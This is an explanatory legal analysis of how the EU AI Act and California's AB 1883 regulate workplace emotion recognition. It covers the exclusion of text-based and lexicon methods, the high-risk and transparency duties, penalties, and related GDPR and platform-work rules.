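Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to both sellers and users of such systems. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025), the main guide to the ban's scope, interprets "workplace" broadly enough to include job applicants, contractors, trainees and volunteers.

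The Act justifies the ban partly on scientific grounds. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, cites the limited reliability, specificity and generalisability of emotion recognition, which are three of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues applied to facial expressions. The guidelines add that workers and students are in an especially vulnerable position.

The guidelines give many examples:

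| Use | Status |
|---|---|
| Counting how often a news presenter smiles | Not emotion recognition |
| Inferring from a frown that an employee is angry with customers | Banned |
| Detecting anger in the voices of call-centre staff | Banned |
| Detecting anger in the voices of a call centre's customers | Outside this ban |
| Tracking students' eyes in an online exam to catch cheating | Outside this ban, unless the system also infers emotions such as anxiety |
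| Warning a driver who is tired | Not emotion recognition, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Inferring emotions from how an employee types | Banned |
| Inferring emotions from the words of a text | Outside this ban |

The distinction between a smile and happiness matches the evidence, since a camera can record a movement much more reliably than it can identify a feeling. But it also means a shop could probably count its cashiers' smiles and base their bonuses on the total without breaking this ban, provided the system drew no conclusion about their feelings.

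The Commission interprets the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve medical devices with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. Employers may not use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression, or to monitor general stress, so calling a system that analyses voices for distress a health measure would not exempt it. Employers may measure stress where it poses a specific danger, such as when someone operates hazardous machinery, but may not reuse the data to judge performance.

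It is less clear whether such a system would be lawful if only the employee saw the result. The Commission allows emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results do not reach the human resources department or affect the person's job. But it says that assessing employees' well-being is not a medical use, and it makes no exception for private results.

### Why written text falls outside the ban

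The distress detector in the earlier example read work messages, so on the Commission's interpretation the ban would not apply to it, even if managers received a weekly list of names. This is because the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Such data come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, and do not include the words a person chooses.

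This makes the legal term much narrower than the one researchers use. In the review by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, "emotion recognition" was the most common name for the task, appearing in about 42% of papers, although many of the systems in those papers analyze only text.

The article that contains the ban does not mention biometric data. It refers to AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" instead of using the Act's defined term for emotion recognition. In its guidelines, the European Commission limits the ban to biometric data to keep it consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. That reading is reasonable, but a court could decide that the drafters chose different words because they wanted a wider ban. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision.

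Outsiders often misjudge what a writer felt, so accuracy does not justify the exclusion of text. A better argument is that people have some control over what they write, while it is hard to get through a working day without showing their face or speaking. But most office workers also have to write messages, and they cannot easily avoid software that scans every message.

The ban would apply to a system that detected anger from the pitch of an employee's voice during a call. If the system instead transcribed the call and analysed only the words, the employer could argue that the ban did not apply because the inference came from text. The guidelines' examples do not settle this case.

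### Duties for uses the EU allows

Emotion recognition from biometric data remains legal in most other settings, but the Act classes it as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples:

- police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture"
- cameras that scan a concert audience for anger
- games that measure a player's frustration
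- call-centre software that judges from customers' voices how satisfied they are
- a smartwatch that tells its wearer what mood they are in, even if nobody else sees the result

The Commission's guidelines, still a draft in May 2026, do not class text-based AI companions as high-risk in themselves, but a companion that also inferred emotions from voice or video calls could be high-risk. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding but will probably become a benchmark for regulators.

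Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and design each system so that people can oversee it. They must also tell the organisations that use the system how accurate it is, including for particular groups where appropriate. These requirements turn several of Mohammad's recommendations into legal duties. However, the technical documentation is for regulators, so it does not replace a public datasheet.

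These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment in force since 27 July, moved the start date for uses such as these from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

The duty to inform people has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, organisations that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it that it is operating, whether the analysis happens live or later. They do not have to explain its purpose, so the duty falls well short of Ong's standard for consent. A call centre, for example, could tell callers that it analyses their emotions without saying whether it wants to calm them or sell them something.

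The same article requires developers to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. This duty does cover text, and it puts Mohammad's advice on disclosure into law. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the transparency rules, and €35 million or 7% for breaking the ban on emotion recognition at work.

### Other EU rules that cover text

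Analysing the text of staff messages can still be illegal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system outside the Act's bans may break other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR gives special protection to health data, which could well include a score that marks an employee as probably depressed. An employer would also need a legal basis for reading the messages, and employees' consent is a weak basis.

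The AI Act has a separate high-risk category for employment, which does not depend on biometric data. It includes systems that evaluate job candidates or monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A language model that scored employees' messages for managers would probably belong there, so from December 2027 its developer would face the high-risk duties, which would regulate the system but not ban it.

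The EU has gone further for people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. A 2024 directive forbids platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems to process personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, with no exception for text. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A courier's messages to the platform may therefore have stronger protection from emotion analysis than an office worker's emails.

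### California's AB 1883

Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI at work on 30 September 2026. One of them, Assembly Bill 1883, forbids public and private employers from using an AI surveillance tool on employees to infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect data from the nervous system.

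The California law appears to cover AI analysis of written messages. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), defines a workplace surveillance tool as any system that collects employees' data, activities, communications, actions, biometrics or behaviours by means other than a person's direct observation. Because this definition is not limited to biometric data, an AI program that collected work emails and flagged distressed employees would seem to be illegal there, although the EU's ban would not apply to it. No court has yet tested this reading.

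The Californian law is narrower in other respects. It defines an employee as someone an employer employs, which seems to exclude job applicants, so a company might still be able to analyse emotions in job interviews. The law also refers to *an individual's* emotional state, and an employer might argue that this does not cover a team's average mood. That argument would be weak if the software had to score each person's messages to calculate the average.

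The ban has two exemptions. One covers aircraft development and national security, military, space or defence work, but only where the employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with federal law or a federal contract. The other covers surveillance tools used "to ensure safety". The law does not define safety, and an employer could claim that detecting distress prevents accidents or violence. The EU guidelines are much stricter on this point, because they require an employer to show that the use is necessary and that no less intrusive method would work.

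Employers face a penalty of up to $500 for each violation, but the law does not say what counts as one violation. The penalty for an unlawful system that monitors 1,000 employees could reach $500,000 if each employee counts separately, or only $500 if the whole system counts as one violation, which would hardly deter anyone. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also ask a court to stop the practice and award punitive damages.

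The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. An earlier version also banned inferences from the way people walk and most uses of facial recognition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show that lawmakers also removed a clause that let employees sue. The final text still lists employees among those who may recover a penalty but does not explain how.

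The law sets no start date, but Californian laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year, which would be 2027, according to the law firm Wiley in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. Another of the four laws, Senate Bill 947, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It forbids employers to discipline or dismiss someone based solely on an automated system, and requires a person to corroborate any such decision based mainly on one.

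### Where lexicon methods escape

A program that only counts words from a lexicon may also fall outside both laws for a second reason, which is that it may not count as AI. Both the EU and California define AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output. A word counter follows a rule that a person wrote, such as "add up the anger words and divide by the length of the text". A recital in the AI Act excludes systems that only carry out such rules. A product that feeds lexicon scores into a trained model would probably still count as AI.

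The EU AI Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A university team that studies loneliness in social media posts therefore has no duties under the Act, even if it uses a language model, though the GDPR still applies to any personal data.

The table compares the main principles with the two legal systems. The last column describes an employer whose only method is counting emotion words in staff messages.

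| Principle | EU AI Act | California | Word counts on staff messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not claim to determine a person's emotions | Bans inference from biometric data at work and in education | AB 1883 bans AI inference about employees from any data | Outside the EU ban; probably outside AB 1883 if the program is not AI |
| Tell people about the analysis | Notice for biometric systems since August 2026 | No notice rule in AB 1883 | No duty under either law; the GDPR may require notice |
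| Obtain meaningful consent | No general consent rule | Consent does not lift the ban in AB 1883 | No duty under either law; the GDPR may apply |
| Do not automate decisions fully | Human oversight of high-risk systems from December 2027 | SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal from July 2027 | SB 947 may apply if the employer acts on the scores |
| Test for bias and document accuracy | Required for high-risk systems from December 2027 | No rule in AB 1883 | Voluntary |
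| Describe annotators and publish their individual answers | No duty to publish | No rule in AB 1883 | Voluntary |

A Californian company barred from using a language model to look for distress in staff emails could have an incentive to count words such as *hopeless* and *exhausted* instead. The law might permit this, even though word counting is less accurate for individuals and would give employees no more privacy than before.
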